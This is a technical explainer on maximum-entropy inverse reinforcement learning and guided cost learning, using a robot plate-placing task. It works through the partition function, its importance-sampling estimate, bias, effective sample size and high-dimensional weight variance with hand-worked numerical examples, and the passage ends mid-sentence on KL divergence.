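# Guided cost learning and sampling the partition function in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

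## The maximum-entropy model of demonstrations and its partition function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from recordings of someone doing a task, an objective that would explain how they did it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the objective, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores well on it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to pass on skills and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Control engineers call the same problem inverse optimal control and usually work with a cost, which is the negative of a reward.

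*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a maximum-entropy formulation of IRL as the most popular. This formulation treats each demonstration as a random draw from a distribution in which low-cost behaviour is likely and high-cost behaviour is unlikely. The distribution needs a normalising constant, called the partition function, to make its probabilities add up to one. This constant is so hard to compute that much later research consists of ways to estimate or avoid it. Guided cost learning, an algorithm published by three Berkeley researchers in 2016, estimates it from trajectories that a robot produces while it is still learning the task.

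### Why infer a cost at all

In one task from *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016), a robot arm holding a plate has to put it gently into a particular slot of a dish rack. Twenty times a second, a computer reads the state of the arm and sends a torque to each of the arm's seven joint motors. The state is a list of 32 numbers: seven joint angles, the positions in space of three points on the gripper, and the velocities of all these. The action is the seven torques. A run lasts five seconds, or 100 time steps, and its whole sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, written τ. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the dynamics are the physics that turn a state and an action into the next state.

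A cost function scores states and actions. For the plate task, it should be low when the gripper is in the right place at the right speed and high when the plate hits the rack. When Finn and colleagues wrote such a cost by hand, it produced a fast, overly aggressive motion that cracked a plate during learning. They collected their demonstrations by guiding the arm through the task by hand a few times, which was much easier than writing a cost.

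Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions without learning a cost function. Its well-known weakness is that small errors carry the robot into states that no demonstration covers, where the errors grow. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of driving across a city. A copied policy may reproduce a right turn at one junction and still be useless at a junction the expert never visited, whereas a preference for fast roads with few stop signs applies at both. Finn's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that the expert's body may have different degrees of freedom from the robot's. Similarly, in the plate task, a person who moves the arm supplies forces that the motors must later supply, so the recording is a better guide to what the motion should achieve than to which torques will achieve it.

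Demonstrations never determine a unique cost. For example, if every trajectory costs zero, every trajectory is optimal, including the demonstrated ones. Some early methods dealt with this by looking for a cost under which the demonstrations beat all alternatives by a clear margin. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected that people demonstrate imperfectly, so there may be no single cost that achieves this. They wanted a model in which a demonstrator could make mistakes.

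### The model

Their starting point was the principle of maximum entropy: among all the probability distributions that fit the data, choose the most spread-out one, because any other choice adds a preference for which the data give no warrant. Suppose that the cost of a trajectory is a weighted sum of measurable features, θ·f(τ), such as the final distance from the slot or the speed at contact. "Fitting the data" then means that the average features under the distribution equal the average features of the demonstrations. To find the distribution, maximise the entropy −∫ p(τ) log p(τ) dτ subject to that constraint and to the probabilities adding up to one. With multipliers θ and λ for the two constraints, setting the derivative to zero gives

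−log p(τ) − 1 − θ·f(τ) + λ = 0,

so p(τ) is proportional to exp(−θ·f(τ)). The multipliers that enforce the match turn out to be the weights of the cost.

Guided cost learning uses the same exponential form with an arbitrary cost function c_θ, in practice a neural network with parameters θ:

p(τ) = exp(−c_θ(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = ∫ exp(−c_θ(τ)) dτ.

Here c_θ(τ) is the sum of the costs c_θ(s_t, a_t) over the time steps, and the integral runs over every feasible trajectory. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching argument for the exponential form no longer holds once the cost is nonlinear, though the method still seems to work well in practice. For a neural cost, the model is therefore better regarded as an assumption about demonstrators than as a consequence of the maximum-entropy principle.

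The model assumes that two trajectories of equal cost are equally likely, and that each extra unit of cost divides the probability by e, about 2.7. A demonstrator who obeys the model mostly does well, sometimes does slightly badly and almost never does terribly. The scale of the cost therefore reflects how consistently the demonstrator does well. Multiplying every cost by ten makes the model describe a near-perfect expert, while dividing by ten makes it describe a careless one. Adding a constant to the cost of every trajectory does not change the probabilities, because the same factor appears in the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

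This form of the model assumes deterministic dynamics, in which a state and an action determine the next state. The starting state and the actions then determine all later states, so the density and its normalising constant can be defined over action sequences alone, as in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019). In the plate task, Z is then an integral over 700 dimensions, with seven torques at each of 100 steps.

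Normalising at each step, over the actions available there, avoids the large integral over whole trajectories but can give equally good routes different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues showed this with a small road map in which three routes of equal merit lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. If the driver picks each action according to the value of the best route that follows it, the separate route gets probability one half and the two that share a start get a quarter each. The probabilities are different again on the return trip. Normalising over whole trajectories gives each route a third.

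### The likelihood and its gradient

Learning the cost means choosing θ so that the demonstrations are as probable as possible. Taking minus the logarithm of p(τ) and averaging over N demonstrations τ_i gives the quantity to minimise:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i c_θ(τ_i) + log Z(θ).

The first term is the mean cost of the demonstrations, and its gradient is the mean of dc_θ/dθ over them. For the second term, differentiate under the integral sign:

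d log Z/dθ = (1/Z) ∫ −(dc_θ/dθ) exp(−c_θ(τ)) dτ = −E_p[dc_θ/dθ],

because exp(−c_θ(τ))/Z is the model's own density p(τ). Putting the two together,

dL/dθ = E_demo[dc_θ/dθ] − E_p[dc_θ/dθ].

The gradient is the difference between the average of dc_θ/dθ over the demonstrations and its average over trajectories from the current model. Training stops when the two averages are equal. With a linear cost, dc_θ/dθ is the feature vector, so this condition is the feature matching that Ziebart and colleagues started from. L is also convex in that case, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, as it can when the cost is a neural network.

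A toy version of the plate task illustrates the two terms. The arm can only place the plate gently (A), place it with a clatter (B) or miss the slot (C). Out of ten demonstrations, eight are A and two are B. Each outcome has its own adjustable cost, and the costs start out equal, so the model gives each outcome a probability of one third. The gradient for each cost is the outcome's share of the demonstrations minus its probability under the model: 0.80 − 0.33 = +0.47 for A, 0.20 − 0.33 = −0.13 for B, and −0.33 for C. Gradient descent therefore lowers the cost of A and raises the other two. The cost of B rises even though people demonstrated it, because the model initially produces it too often. The difference between the costs of B and A settles at log 4, about 1.39, which makes B a quarter as likely as A. Nobody demonstrated C, so its cost keeps rising indefinitely unless a penalty or the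 limited flexibility of the cost function prevents it.

The first term only pushes down the cost of demonstrations, so without the second term nothing would stop the cost from falling for all trajectories. Lowering every cost by k raises log Z by exactly k, which cancels the gain from the first term. The likelihood therefore improves only when the cost of demonstrations falls relative to that of other trajectories.

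This is why one cannot drop Z, as statisticians routinely do with normalising constants. The probability of the starting state and, where the dynamics are random, the transition probabilities also enter the likelihood, but they do not depend on θ and vanish on differentiation. Z also drops out when one compares two trajectories under a fixed cost, because the ratio of their probabilities is exp of the difference in cost, so a robot that only follows a finished cost does not need it. Learning, however, compares different costs on the same trajectories, and Z differs from one cost to the next. In Finn and colleagues' plate experiments, the cost was a sum of squares of the network's outputs plus a fixed penalty on torque, so it could never be negative. Without log Z, training could have driven those outputs to zero and produced a cost that did not depend on where the plate went.

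### Computing Z exactly

In a small discrete problem, Z is a sum over paths. Listing the paths is hopeless even there: two choices per step over 100 steps make about 10³⁰ of them. Ziebart and colleagues used dynamic programming instead, which works because the exponential of a sum of costs is a product, and products along shared stretches of path need computing only once. Let Z(s, k) be the partition function for paths that start in state s with k steps left. Set Z(s, 0) = 1 and work backwards with

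Z(s, k) = Σ_a exp(−c_θ(s, a)) · Z(s′, k − 1),

where s′ is the state to which action a leads. The value at the starting state, with all the steps left, is the partition function. Each action's share of the sum is its probability in that state. A second pass, forwards from the start, uses those probabilities to work out how often the model visits each state, and this yields the second half of the gradient.

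The researchers applied the method to the road network around Pittsburgh, which they modeled as a deterministic problem with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions as actions. The demonstrations were GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips withheld from training, the most likely route under the learned cost matched the driver's route for 79% of the distance on average, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. To speed up training, however, they used a restricted class of reasonably good paths rather than all possible ones.

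We can list the states of a road map and know in advance where each action leads, but we can do neither for a robot arm. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one backward pass over a general transition table takes on the order of H·|S|²·|A| operations, for H steps, |S| states and |A| actions. Dividing each of the plate task's 32 state variables into ten levels would give 10³² states. A finer grid would give even more, and the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The backward pass also needs the next state s′, so it requires a model of what happens when a plate touches a rack, including friction and stiffness that nobody has measured.

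### The nested loop

Z can be computed without a table. Gleave and Toyer point out that computing it is equivalent to solving a reinforcement learning problem to optimality, where the policy is rewarded for randomness (its entropy) as well as low cost. With deterministic dynamics, log Z is the highest achievable value of entropy minus expected cost. So one could run a reinforcement learning algorithm on the arm until it converges, sample trajectories from the resulting policy, and use them for the second term of the gradient, without a model of the physics.

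But the answer holds for only one value of θ. Each update to the cost changes the optimal policy, so the control problem has to be solved again. Most early IRL algorithms worked this way, solving a complete control problem in every iteration of cost learning. This is slow on a computer. On a physical arm, suppose for illustration that each solution takes 100 five-second runs and that the cost needs 1,000 updates. Learning would then take 100,000 runs, or nearly six days of continuous motion, not counting the time to put the plate back in the gripper. Finn and colleagues judged that even an approximate solution in the inner loop was impractical for systems like theirs.

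Economists met the same obstacle much earlier. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that discounted maximum-entropy IRL with a finite set of actions is the same statistical model as the dynamic discrete choice models of econometrics, in which people choose the best option after a private random shock to the value of each. John Rust's 1987 estimation method solves the decision problem afresh for each trial value of the parameters. Kang considers it statistically efficient, but it needs the transition probabilities and becomes computationally unmanageable as the state's dimension grows. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) still names alternating between reward and policy updates as a major bottleneck.

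### A local approximation, and a preview of guided cost learning

An approximation to Z can avoid the inner problem altogether. *Diversity in Action* (2020) lists several for continuous spaces, the crudest of which replaces the whole distribution over trajectories by weighted spikes at the demonstrations. A more refined one comes from Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, who used the Laplace approximation: near a demonstration, replace the total cost by a quadratic function of the actions, which turns the integral into a Gaussian one with a known answer. Write g for the gradient of the total cost with respect to the actions, H for its matrix of second derivatives and d for the number of action variables. Then

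log p ≈ −½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|H| − (d/2) log 2π.

The first term is largest when g is zero, meaning no small change to the actions would lower the cost. The second is larger when the cost rises more steeply around the demonstration. Maximising their sum gives a cost with a sharp local minimum at each demonstration.

The demonstrator need only be locally optimal, which suits many human experts. For example, a skilled driver may take every bend perfectly on a route that is not the shortest. However, the approximation ignores trajectories far from the demonstrations, so a cost function can score well even when a very different trajectory has a lower cost than the demonstrated ones. A more immediate problem for the plate task is that computing g and H requires differentiating through the dynamics, from each torque to all later states, for which Levine and Koltun assumed a known dynamics function.

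Sampling needs no such function, because the real arm supplies the consequences of each action, and Finn and colleagues gave this as their reason for choosing it. Guided cost learning runs the arm with its current controller, estimates Z from the resulting trajectories (weighting each one to correct for how likely the controller was to produce it), and uses the estimate to update the cost. It then improves the controller by one step under the new cost and runs the arm again. The procedure never has to solve the control problem fully for an intermediate cost, and it returns both a cost and a controller that can carry out the task. For the plate, it replaced the integral over 700 dimensions with a sum over roughly a hundred trajectories.

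## Estimating the partition function by importance sampling

An average over sampled robot runs can stand in for the integral over 700 dimensions, because any integral becomes an average once there is a distribution to average over. Let q(τ) be a distribution from which one can draw trajectories and whose density one can compute. Multiplying and dividing the integrand by q gives

Z = ∫ exp(−c_θ(τ)) dτ = ∫ q(τ) · [exp(−c_θ(τ)) / q(τ)] dτ = E_q[exp(−c_θ(τ)) / q(τ)].

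The ratio in the brackets, w(τ) = exp(−c_θ(τ)) / q(τ), is the importance weight of the trajectory, and Z is its mean under q. Given M trajectories τ_j from q, the natural estimate is the mean of their weights:

Ẑ = (1/M) Σ_j w_j.

Statisticians call this importance sampling, and q is the sampling distribution. Dividing by q corrects for uneven sampling. If q produces one trajectory twice as often as another, each appearance of that trajectory in the sum counts half as much.

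The derivation has one condition, that q be positive wherever the target distribution is (*Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, 2025). Since exp(−c) is positive for every finite cost, q must give positive density to every feasible trajectory, however high its cost. A controller that adds Gaussian noise to its torques meets this condition in theory, because every torque then has positive density. But most torques have such low density that a hundred runs will almost certainly not include them.

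### Four trajectories by hand

Suppose that the plate can end up in only four places, 0, 1, 2 or 5 cm from the slot, with one trajectory leading to each. Let the cost be θ times the distance, and let θ be 1 for now. The costs are then 0, 1, 2 and 5, and

Z = 1 + 0.368 + 0.135 + 0.007 ≈ 1.510.

Dividing each term by Z gives the model's probabilities: 66.2%, 24.4%, 9.0% and 0.4%.

If the sum were too long to compute, we could estimate it by sampling trajectories from q. When q is uniform, each trajectory has probability ¼ and weight 4 exp(−c), so the four weights are 4, 1.47, 0.54 and 0.03. Their average is 1.510, which equals the exact sum, but a single draw can be far off because it gives 4 a quarter of the time and 0.03 another quarter.

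If q is the model, the weight is exp(−c) divided by exp(−c)/Z, which is Z. Every trajectory then has the weight 1.510, so the variance is zero and one draw gives the exact answer. LLorente and Martino (2025), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, derive the general result that the model is the best sampling distribution for estimating Z. However, computing the model's density requires knowing Z.

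### The gradient

Putting Ẑ in place of Z in the negative log-likelihood gives a loss that one can compute from N demonstrations and M samples:

L̂(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i c_θ(τ_i) + log (1/M) Σ_j w_j.

To differentiate the second term, note that θ enters w_j only through the cost. The trajectory is a recording, and its density under q is a stored number, even if q is a controller that was trained on an earlier version of the cost. Hence dw_j/dθ = −w_j · dc_θ(τ_j)/dθ, and the chain rule for the logarithm puts the sum of the weights underneath:

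dL̂/dθ = (1/N) Σ_i dc_θ(τ_i)/dθ − Σ_j (w_j / Σ_k w_k) · dc_θ(τ_j)/dθ.

The first term is the average over demonstrations, as before. The second replaces the average over the model with an average over samples, each weighted by its share of the total weight. The shares add up to one, so statisticians call this a self-normalised estimate. The factor 1/M has cancelled. In their loss, Finn and colleagues estimate Z by the mean of the weights, but in their gradient they use Z for the sum. Using the mean in the gradient makes the second term M times too large.

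Gleave and Toyer derive the same formula by starting with the exact gradient, which contains an expectation under the model. They rewrite that expectation as the mean of w · dc_θ/dθ under q divided by the mean of w under q. Estimating both means from the same samples gives the shares above. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already used a gradient of this kind for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Finn and colleagues derived it for any differentiable cost.

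For one step by hand, take five demonstrations, four that end at the slot and one that ends 1 cm away, so the mean demonstrated distance is 0.2 cm. The derivative of the cost with respect to θ is simply the distance. Suppose that four draws from the uniform q happen to produce each trajectory once. The weights add up to 6.04, and the weighted mean distance is

(4 × 0 + 1.47 × 1 + 0.54 × 2 + 0.03 × 5) / 6.04 ≈ 0.445.

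The gradient is 0.2 − 0.445 = −0.245. With a step size of 1, gradient descent raises θ from 1 to 1.245, which increases the cost of distance. The model's mean distance falls from 0.445 to 0.338 cm, closer to the demonstrators' 0.2, and the exact loss falls from 0.612 to 0.566.

The plain mean distance of the four samples is 2 cm, so without weights the gradient would be −1.8. It would stay at −1.8 for every θ, since the samples do not change, and θ would grow for ever. With weights, a larger θ gives the nearer trajectories more weight, and the gradient shrinks to zero as the weighted mean distance of the samples approaches the mean distance of the demonstrations.

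Most samples don't contain each trajectory exactly once. If the sample contains only the two trajectories that end at 1 cm and 5 cm, the weights are 1.47 and 0.03, and the weighted mean distance is 1.07 cm. The estimated gradient is −0.87, which has the right sign but is more than three times the correct size.

### Backpropagation through a neural cost

If a neural network replaces θ times distance as the cost, dc_θ/dθ becomes a vector with thousands of entries, but the procedure hardly changes. The network computes a cost for every time step of every demonstration and sample, and these add up to each trajectory's cost. The samples' costs and stored densities determine their weights, and therefore each sample's share of the total weight. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's gradient, then starts from a coefficient of 1/N for each demonstration and minus its share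 for each sample. All 100 steps of a trajectory receive the same coefficient because the trajectory's cost is a plain sum over them.

A sampled run in which the plate hits the rack therefore has little influence once its cost is high, because its share is close to zero. The most influential samples are those whose current cost is low relative to how often q produces them. Gradient descent raises their cost, unless they resemble demonstrations closely enough for the first term to cancel the increase.

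Each update changes the costs of the trajectories, so the program has to recompute the weights. It does not need new runs of the robot, because the existing trajectories are still valid samples from q and their densities under q have not changed. The inner loop can therefore adjust the cost function many times between batches of physical runs.

A density that is a product of 700 Gaussian factors can easily be too large or too small for a computer to store, so it is safer to work with logarithms. The share of sample j is exp(a_j) / Σ_k exp(a_k), with a_j = −c_θ(τ_j) − log q(τ_j). Subtracting the largest a_k from every a_j leaves the shares unchanged and prevents overflow.

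### Which estimates are biased

An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average over repeated draws. The importance-sampling estimate Ẑ is unbiased, but log Ẑ, which appears in the loss, and the estimated gradient that trains the cost are biased. The table gives the average results over many repetitions of the four-trajectory example with a uniform q and θ = 1 (the row for 100 trajectories uses large-sample approximations).

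| Trajectories drawn | Average Ẑ | Average log Ẑ | Average weighted mean distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.510 | −0.614 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.510 | −0.030 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 1.510 | 0.407 | 0.451 |
| Exact value | 1.510 | 0.412 | 0.445 |

**The estimate of Z is unbiased.** Each weight has mean Z, so the average of M weights also has mean Z, even when M is 1. However, Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) warn in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* that an unbiased estimate of a partition function can be far too low almost every time, with rare, enormous values bringing its mean up to the true value.

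**The estimate of log Z is too low on average.** The logarithm is a concave function: it drops further for an estimate that is too small than it rises for one that is too large by the same amount. Jensen's inequality makes this precise: E[log Ẑ] ≤ log E[Ẑ] = log Z. The size of the shortfall follows from a second-order expansion, which *Learning Energy-Based Models by Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (2020) gives as

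E[log Ẑ] ≈ log Z − Var(Ẑ) / (2Z²).

Since Var(Ẑ) is the variance of a single weight divided by M, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/M. In the example it is about 0.51/M, or 0.005 for 100 trajectories. The approximation is poor for very small samples, because the true shortfall with one trajectory is 1.03 rather than 0.51. The variance can be a much more serious problem with real trajectories.

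Grosse and colleagues use Markov's inequality to show that log Ẑ exceeds log Z by more than b with probability below e^(−b). An overestimate of more than 5 therefore happens less than 0.7% of the time, but no such limit applies to underestimates.

Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2014), in *Accurate and Conservative Estimates of MRF Log-likelihood using Reverse Annealing*, point out that when Z is in the denominator of the likelihood, as it is in maximum-entropy IRL, underestimating Z overstates the likelihood of the data. They studied a more elaborate relative of the estimator above on Boltzmann machines, networks of two-valued variables. Even with that estimator, the log-likelihood could be tens of units too high, with little sign that anything was wrong. By the same logic, a low L̂ may mean that the cost explains the demonstrations well, or only that the samples missed most of Z.

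In training, this is worse than a misleading score, because gradient descent adjusts the parameters to make L̂ small. By the expansion above, the average L̂ is roughly the true loss minus Var(Ẑ)/(2Z²), so it can be reduced either by fitting the demonstrations better or by finding a cost for which the samples estimate Z badly. In the four-trajectory example, suppose the sample contains only the trajectories that end at 2 and 5 cm. The demonstrations end at 0 and 1 cm, so each unit increase in θ adds 0.2 to the first term of L̂ and subtracts about 2 from the second. The estimated loss therefore falls without limit, but the true loss cannot, because Z includes the trajectory that ends at the slot, whose cost stays at zero.

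Finn and colleagues had this problem on their tasks, where the loss frequently became unbounded when computed on small batches of samples. They fixed it by adding the batch's demonstrations to the samples. Each demonstration then appears in both terms of the loss, so the estimate of Z can no longer vanish while the demonstrations have low cost, and L̂ is bounded below. The demonstrations now need a density too. The density of a person's movements is unknown, so Finn and colleagues approximated it with a Gaussian.

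**The gradient estimate is biased but consistent**, meaning that it converges to the right value as M grows. The numerator and denominator of the weighted average are each unbiased (up to the factor 1/M that they share), but a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. With M = 1, the only sample has a share of w/w = 1 whatever its weight, so there is no correction for uneven sampling, and the average estimate in the table is 2 cm, the plain mean under q. The correction is partial with two samples and almost complete with a hundred.

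The self-normalised gradient is the exact gradient of L̂, so its bias is the gradient with respect to θ of the bias of log Ẑ. This bias pulls the parameters towards costs for which log Ẑ underestimates log Z by more on average.

With a reasonable number of samples, however, the bias is usually the smaller part of the error. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) gives both the bias and the mean squared error of the self-normalised estimate as order 1/k for k samples. The typical random error is the square root of the mean squared error, so it shrinks only as 1/√k. With 100 trajectories from the uniform q, the weighted mean distance is 0.006 cm too high on average, while its random error is typically about 0.07 cm. *BR-SNIS* (Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues, 2022) repeatedly resamples from the same draws and weights, which reduces the bias substantially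 without increasing the variance. This would help most when there are few samples.

Self-normalising also has advantages. The result is a weighted average, so it always lies between the smallest and largest sampled values, as Llorente and Martino note. Even an inaccurate weighted mean distance cannot exceed 5 cm, whereas Ẑ has no such upper limit in general. Any constant factor in q also cancels, so we need to know the sampling density only up to scale. Outside robotics, *Convergence Rates of Biased Stochastic Optimization for Learning Sparse Ising Models* (2012) uses the same weighted average to fit networks of interacting two-valued variables, and analyses training as gradient descent with a biased, noisy gradient.

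Sampling from the model itself removes all error from Ẑ, but the gradient estimate stays noisy because the sampled trajectories still differ from one another. In the example, 100 draws from the model give a random error in the mean distance of about 0.07 cm, the same as 100 draws from the uniform distribution.

### Why the dynamics can stay unknown

The weight of a trajectory contains q(τ), the probability that the robot would produce exactly that sequence of states and actions. This seems to require a model of the physics after all. Written out for a policy π that runs in an environment with transition probabilities T, it is

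q(τ) = p(s_1) · Π_t π(a_t | s_t) · Π_t T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

We know the action probabilities, because we programmed the controller, but not T.

The way out is that the same unknown factors belong in the model of the demonstrator, who acts under the same physics. If the model is p(τ) ∝ p(s_1) · Π_t T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) · exp(−c_θ(τ)), then the weight is the part in front of the normalising constant divided by q(τ). The starting probability and every transition probability cancel:

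w(τ) = exp(−c_θ(τ)) / Π_t π(a_t | s_t).

Boularias and colleagues make this cancellation in their gradient. Their model also contains a baseline policy, so their weight has the baseline's action probabilities in the numerator and the sampling policy's in the denominator. If the baseline is uniform over a fixed set of actions, it contributes the same factor to every trajectory's weight, and normalising the weights cancels that factor.

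The environment still affects the estimate through the samples. If the rack is slippery, the plate slips in the right proportion of runs, and nobody has to measure the friction. This works only if the samples follow the same physics as the model. An inaccurate simulator generates runs with its own transition probabilities, which do not cancel against the real ones.

The model in the guided cost learning paper has no transition term. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, note in a footnote that this assumes deterministic dynamics. Under that assumption, there is no transition probability to cancel, and q contributes only the density of the actions.

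The omission matters if the shorter formula is applied literally to a random environment. Suppose that one torque command puts the plate in the slot 90% of the time and makes it slip 10% of the time, and that both outcomes have the same cost. Dividing exp(−c) by the action probability alone gives both outcomes the same weight, so slips make up a tenth of the weighted total, which matches their true frequency. Dividing by the full probability of the trajectory gives each slip nine times the weight of each success, so slips make up half of the total. The transition probabilities must therefore appear in both the numerator and the denominator, or in neither.

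## Why the importance weights vary so much

The estimate Ẑ is right on average, but a robot collects one batch of runs, and a single batch can be far off. How far depends on how unequal the weights are. Since exp(−c_θ(τ)) equals Z · p(τ), where p is the model's density, the weight of a trajectory is

w(τ) = Z · p(τ) / q(τ).

A trajectory that the model favours and q seldom produces therefore has a very large weight. The variance of the weights under q is

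Var(w) = E_q[w²] − Z² = Z² · (E_q[(p/q)²] − 1) = Z² · χ²(p‖q).

The last factor is the chi-square divergence of the model from q, which is zero when the two distributions agree and has no upper limit. Minimising the variance of the weights is therefore the same as minimising this divergence, as *Recursive Adaptive Importance Sampling with Optimal Replenishment* (2025) points out. Averaging M weights divides the variance by M, so the typical error of Ẑ, as a fraction of Z, is √(χ²/M). In the four-trajectory example with a uniform q, χ² is 1.02, so 100 sampled trajectories give Z to within about 10%, and about 10,000 give it to within 1%.

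### Effective sample size

Statisticians usually report the inequality of the weights as an effective sample size. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) interprets it as the number of independent draws from the target itself that would give an estimate with the same variance. That number is hard to derive, so practitioners use an approximation that needs only the weights:

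ESS = (Σ_j w_j)² / Σ_j w_j².

If all M weights are equal, the formula gives M. If one weight is much larger than all the others combined, it gives a number close to 1. For the weights 4, 1.47, 0.54 and 0.03, it gives 1.98, so the four trajectories count as about two. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that the formula approaches M / (1 + χ²) in large samples. With the uniform q, 100 trajectories then count as 49.

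The formula for effective sample size does not take into account which quantity the samples are used to estimate. The textbook *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) warns that it cannot fully describe performance on any particular quantity. In the four-trajectory example, 100 uniform draws estimate the mean distance as accurately as 100 draws from the model, although the uniform draws have an effective sample size of only 49.

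### A rare trajectory with most of the weight

Suppose the controller is still poor. It reaches the slot in only 1% of runs and ends at 1, 2 or 5 cm in 33% each. The cost has not changed, so the slot still has a probability of 66% under the model. A run that reaches the slot has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, while runs that end at 1, 2 and 5 cm have weights of 1.11, 0.41 and 0.02.

The chance that n samples all miss a trajectory of probability q is (1 − q)ⁿ. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show that n must be large compared with 1/q. Here, 50 samples all miss the slot with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The table shows each case, assuming the other three outcomes turn up equally often. The gradient is for the five demonstrations used earlier, with a mean distance of 0.2 cm.

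| Runs that reach the slot, out of 50 | Probability | Ẑ | Estimated gradient | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.52 | −1.12 | 28 |
| 1 | 31% | 2.5 | −0.07 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 8% | 4.5 | +0.05 | 2.5 |
| Exact value | | 1.51 | −0.245 | |

The estimate is never close to the true value of 1.51. It is usually a third of that and sometimes several times too large. The gradient is four to five times too large in the most common case, and it has the wrong sign when two runs reach the slot. About 300 samples would reduce the chance of missing the slot to 5%. But χ² is 43 for this q, so the typical error would still be 38%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 4,300 samples.

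The effective sample size is also misleading here. It is high, at 28, when the samples miss the trajectory that makes up two-thirds of Z, and drops to 1.6 when they include it. A high value is therefore little evidence that the samples are adequate, although a low value is a reliable warning, because the formula uses only the weights of trajectories that the robot has produced.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved a general result of this kind about the variance estimated from the samples themselves. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which this estimate will very probably have fallen below the tolerance, and that sample size is the same for every problem, however badly q fits. Since some problems need far more samples than others, the check must sometimes report success too early. (The sample size in the proof is astronomically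 large, but their simulations show the same failure with realistic numbers.)

They suggest a different check, which is to repeat the whole experiment many times, record the largest share of the total weight held by any one sample in each repetition, and average these shares. In the example this average is about 0.3, far above their proposed threshold of 0.01, because two repetitions in five include the slot. However, they also give a case in which the check fails, where a single point has half the target's probability and q almost never produces it. The check also requires many runs on a robot. Twenty repetitions of 50 runs are 1,000 runs, and it would make more sense to use them all in one estimate.

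### Growth with dimension

In high dimensions, small mismatches between the model and q have the same effect as the mismatch in the four-trajectory example. If the action variables are independent under both the model and q, then 1 + χ² is a product with one factor for each variable, which gives 700 factors for the plate task.

The table below gives calculated values for an idealized case in which the model and q are both Gaussian and q is wrong by the same amount in every variable. The last column is the number of samples from q that count as one draw from the model. Each variable multiplies this number by 1/√(1 − ε²) if the model's variance is 1 + ε times that of q, or by exp(δ²) if q's mean is off by δ standard deviations. The variance formula is from *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024).

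| Error of q in each variable | Factor per variable | Factor for 700 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 10% too large | 1.004 | 18 |
| Variance 10% too small | 1.006 | 77 |
| Mean off by 0.1 standard deviations | 1.010 | exp(7) ≈ 1,100 |
| Variance twice the right value | 1.155 | about 5 × 10⁴³ |
| Variance half the right value or less | infinite | infinite |

An error of a tenth of a standard deviation is too small to see in a plot of any one torque, but 700 such errors make 1,000 runs worth less than a single draw from the model. A q that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide, because the ratio p/q grows without limit in the tails. If q's variance is half of p's or less, the weights have infinite variance. Ẑ still converges to Z as the number of samples M grows, but its error no longer shrinks in proportion to 1/√M.

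The case in the fourth row can arise even if the controller's distribution q once matched the model exactly. Suppose it did, and the cost is quadratic in the actions. If training then doubles the cost, the model's variance halves in every direction, so the unchanged q has twice the right variance.

The number 700 probably overstates the difficulty, though, because a direction in which q matches the model contributes a factor of one. If the variance were twice the right value in only 50 directions, the total factor would be about 1,300. *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008) makes a similar point about methods that track a hidden state with weighted samples. It proves for Gaussian problems that one sample gets nearly all the weight as the dimension grows, but argues that this collapse depends on an effective dimension, which can be much smaller than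 the number of variables.

Importance sampling can succeed in even larger spaces if q is well chosen. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, estimated the probability that a randomly disturbed system crosses a threshold, using 100,000 simulated trajectories with 4,000 Gaussian variables each. In the most extreme case, that probability was about 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. The standard method centres q on the most likely way for the event to happen. They proved that this method's relative error grows slowly as the event becomes rarer, but that the error shrinks if q also has the right shape around that centre (their proof covers a neighbourhood of the centre). They could compute where to centre q before drawing any samples because they had equations for their system, but nobody has such equations for a plate touching a rack.

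### How many samples are enough

The variance can exaggerate the number of samples that an accurate estimate needs, because a few enormous and extremely improbable weights can dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore measured the mismatch by the KL divergence of the model from q,

KL(p‖q) = E_p[log(p/q)],

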